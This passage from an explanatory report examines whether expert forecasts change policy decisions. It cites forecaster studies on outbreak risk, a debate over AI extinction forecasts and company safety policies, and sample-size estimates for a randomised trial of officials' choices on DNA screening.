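| Swift Centre's advice | Used by AI companies and a British minister's team | Commissioned, by the centre's account |
| Institute's work on AI companies' safety policies | Affected important decisions | Changed decisions, by the institute's account |
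| XPT | Helped prompt a call for benchmark proposals | Probably contributed to a decision |

The institute has also presented to the US Congressional Budget Office and the British science department, among others. Officials who see a forecast in a presentation may not use it.

There is some direct evidence about beliefs, but it comes from forecasters, and ministers might react differently. Parry and colleagues report that after learning the results of the laboratory trial and seeing one another's forecasts, 26 of 65 participants lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The study can't separate the effect of the trial from the effect of the other forecasts.

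A forecast can also change a decision for the worse. One critic pointed out that superforecasters in the XPT gave AI extinction a very low probability, and argued that the institute's advice might therefore have weakened AI companies' safety policies. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work for these companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts largely agreed. This answers part of the objection, but the two groups could agree and both be wrong.

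### Testing whether forecasts change choices

A randomised experiment could show whether forecasts change officials' choices. In the 2026 debate, Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science experiments, said she knew of no such trial and was planning one. She already uses forecasts in her own work to help decide how many participants an experiment needs.

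A Swift Centre policy-writing competition came close to testing whether forecasts change advice about AI. The Centre published forecasts for five AI scenarios and received 29 briefings recommending what a political leader should do. But every entrant had the forecasts, so nobody can tell what they would have recommended without them.

In a simple trial, researchers would give all the officials the same briefing on, say, DNA screening, and add the forecasts for a randomly chosen half. Suppose 30% of officials would recommend screening without the forecasts and 45% with them. With about 160 officials in each group, the researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. They could recruit that many through civil service training courses.

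Showing that the choices led to fewer epidemics would be far harder. If safeguards cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, researchers would need about 1,800 years with the safeguards and 1,800 without them for the same chance of detecting the effect. They would have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether DNA companies refused more of the dangerous orders sent to test them.

Officials could make it easier to see how forecasts affect their decisions by writing down what they would do at each probability before a forecast arrives. The founder of Cultivate Labs wants funders to study such commitments. A minister who had promised to introduce DNA screening if the forecast risk passed 1% could still break the promise, but would have to explain why.
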